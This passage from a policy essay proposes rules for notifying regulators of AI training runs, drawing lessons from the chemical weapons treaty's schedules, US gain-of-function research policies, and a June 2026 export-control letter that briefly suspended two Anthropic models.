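| Schedule 2, with some industrial uses | BZ, amiton, thiodiglycol | More than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
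| Schedule 3, with large industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | More than 200 tonnes a year |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, routine inspections begin at ten times the quantity that requires a declaration. Inspectors therefore know about many more sites than they have time to visit. AI rules could likewise set a lower threshold for notices than for audits.

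For Schedules 2 and 3, states must also declare the next year's expected activities at least 60 days before the year begins. If a site later plans something extra, the state must report it at least five days before the work starts. An AI developer could similarly file an annual training plan and send a separate notice of any large run it had left out.

Chlorine shows why the treaty needs the second definition. It isn't on the schedules because factories use enormous amounts of it for purposes such as water treatment and making plastics, and listing it would bring in a huge number of ordinary sites. But when attackers used chlorine as a weapon in Syria, it was a chemical weapon under the treaty because of how they used it.

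The Novichok nerve agents exposed a more serious gap. Soviet scientists developed them during the Cold War, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the 1990s. The agents were still not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after contact with the same poison. The general-purpose criterion had made the weapon illegal all along, but no routine declaration rule named the chemical.

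Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the treaty's schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The treaty's implementing body found a nerve agent in his samples. The agent resembled the newly added chemicals but was not on the schedule.

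Besides slow diplomacy, governments may have delayed so long because listing a chemical in the treaty means describing its structure, which could help somebody make it. A public list of AI training methods carries a similar risk, since naming a method as dangerous can suggest that it works. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing the general property that concerns it and sending technical details only to developers.

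The chemical treaty's general clause would have to change to work in an AI notification rule, though. It supports a prohibition, so states can apply it after an attack, when they know what somebody did with the chemical. A training notice is due before anyone has used the model, so the clause would have to refer to what the developer expects the run to produce. Rules on biological research already refer to expected results in this way.

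### Biological experiments defined by their expected results

In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy requiring special review of any experiment that both involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease more harmful or a vaccine less effective. The policy excluded routine work on listed viruses, but it also missed dangerous experiments on unlisted ones.

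A 2024 policy narrowed that gap with two categories. The first still used a list of agents, now longer, with nine experimental outcomes. The second covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or would be able to after the experiment, if researchers expected to make it more dangerous in certain ways. Scientists could therefore no longer avoid review by starting with a harmless, unlisted virus.

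The policy applied when researchers "reasonably anticipated" a listed outcome, meaning that relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts didn't have to be confident that it would happen, but a highly unlikely outcome did not count, even if it was technically possible. An AI rule based on forecasts needs a similarly low threshold and could use the same wording to set it.

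Experts can still be wrong about what they will find. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people and the researchers hadn't expected this result, so a rule based on dangerous agents or expected outcomes would probably have missed the experiment. An AI rule based on expectations therefore needs the updates on surprising checkpoints described earlier.

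The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed that deadline in early September 2025. The order's own definition covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. Dropping the list of agents leaves fewer gaps, but a laboratory has to judge what counts as a significant consequence. With a list, most laboratories would have known that their work was exempt.

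The words "seeks or achieves" also cover two different times, since a scientist knows the goal of an experiment beforehand but learns the result only afterwards. An AI rule should require notice before a run intended to produce a listed result, and soon after a run that produces one unintentionally.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

All of these rules have published wording that companies or researchers can apply. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without any such wording. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but they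 had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. The company couldn't quickly separate these users from everyone else, so it shut off both models for all customers.

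People disagree about why the government acted. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports one theory that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and another that the order continued an existing dispute over military use of its models.

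The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, yet applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a customer who queries a model never sees its weights or code. The government could argue that the answers reveal the technology indirectly, because a rival can use them for distillation. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

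On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

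This kind of discretion allows a government to act quickly. The department restricted the models within hours, whereas it took a year to revise the chip limits, and members of the chemical treaty took more than two years to list the Novichok agents. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, a government could not wait for a scheduled review. A letter can also address the main weakness of any list, which is that it omits what nobody foresaw.

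The drawback is that developers can't tell in advance what will lead to a restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or an agreed danger threshold. Anthropic favours letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a clear and fair process based on technical facts. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that because the administration's voluntary framework was still secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

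Unpredictable powers could be especially damaging to a notification system. If a developer thinks any unusual detail might lead to a letter like this one, it has a reason to report as little as possible, or to describe a new method as a routine change. The government would then learn less about the runs that most deserve attention.

A notification law could keep much of the speed with fewer drawbacks. If the regulator learned of a dangerous training method that wasn't on its list, it could write to all large developers the same day, briefly explain the danger and require notice of any run that uses the method. The requirement would expire after six months unless the regulator added the method to the published list at its next scheduled review. Developers would still face an occasional surprise, but they would know what to report, how long the requirement would last and when they could argue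 against it.
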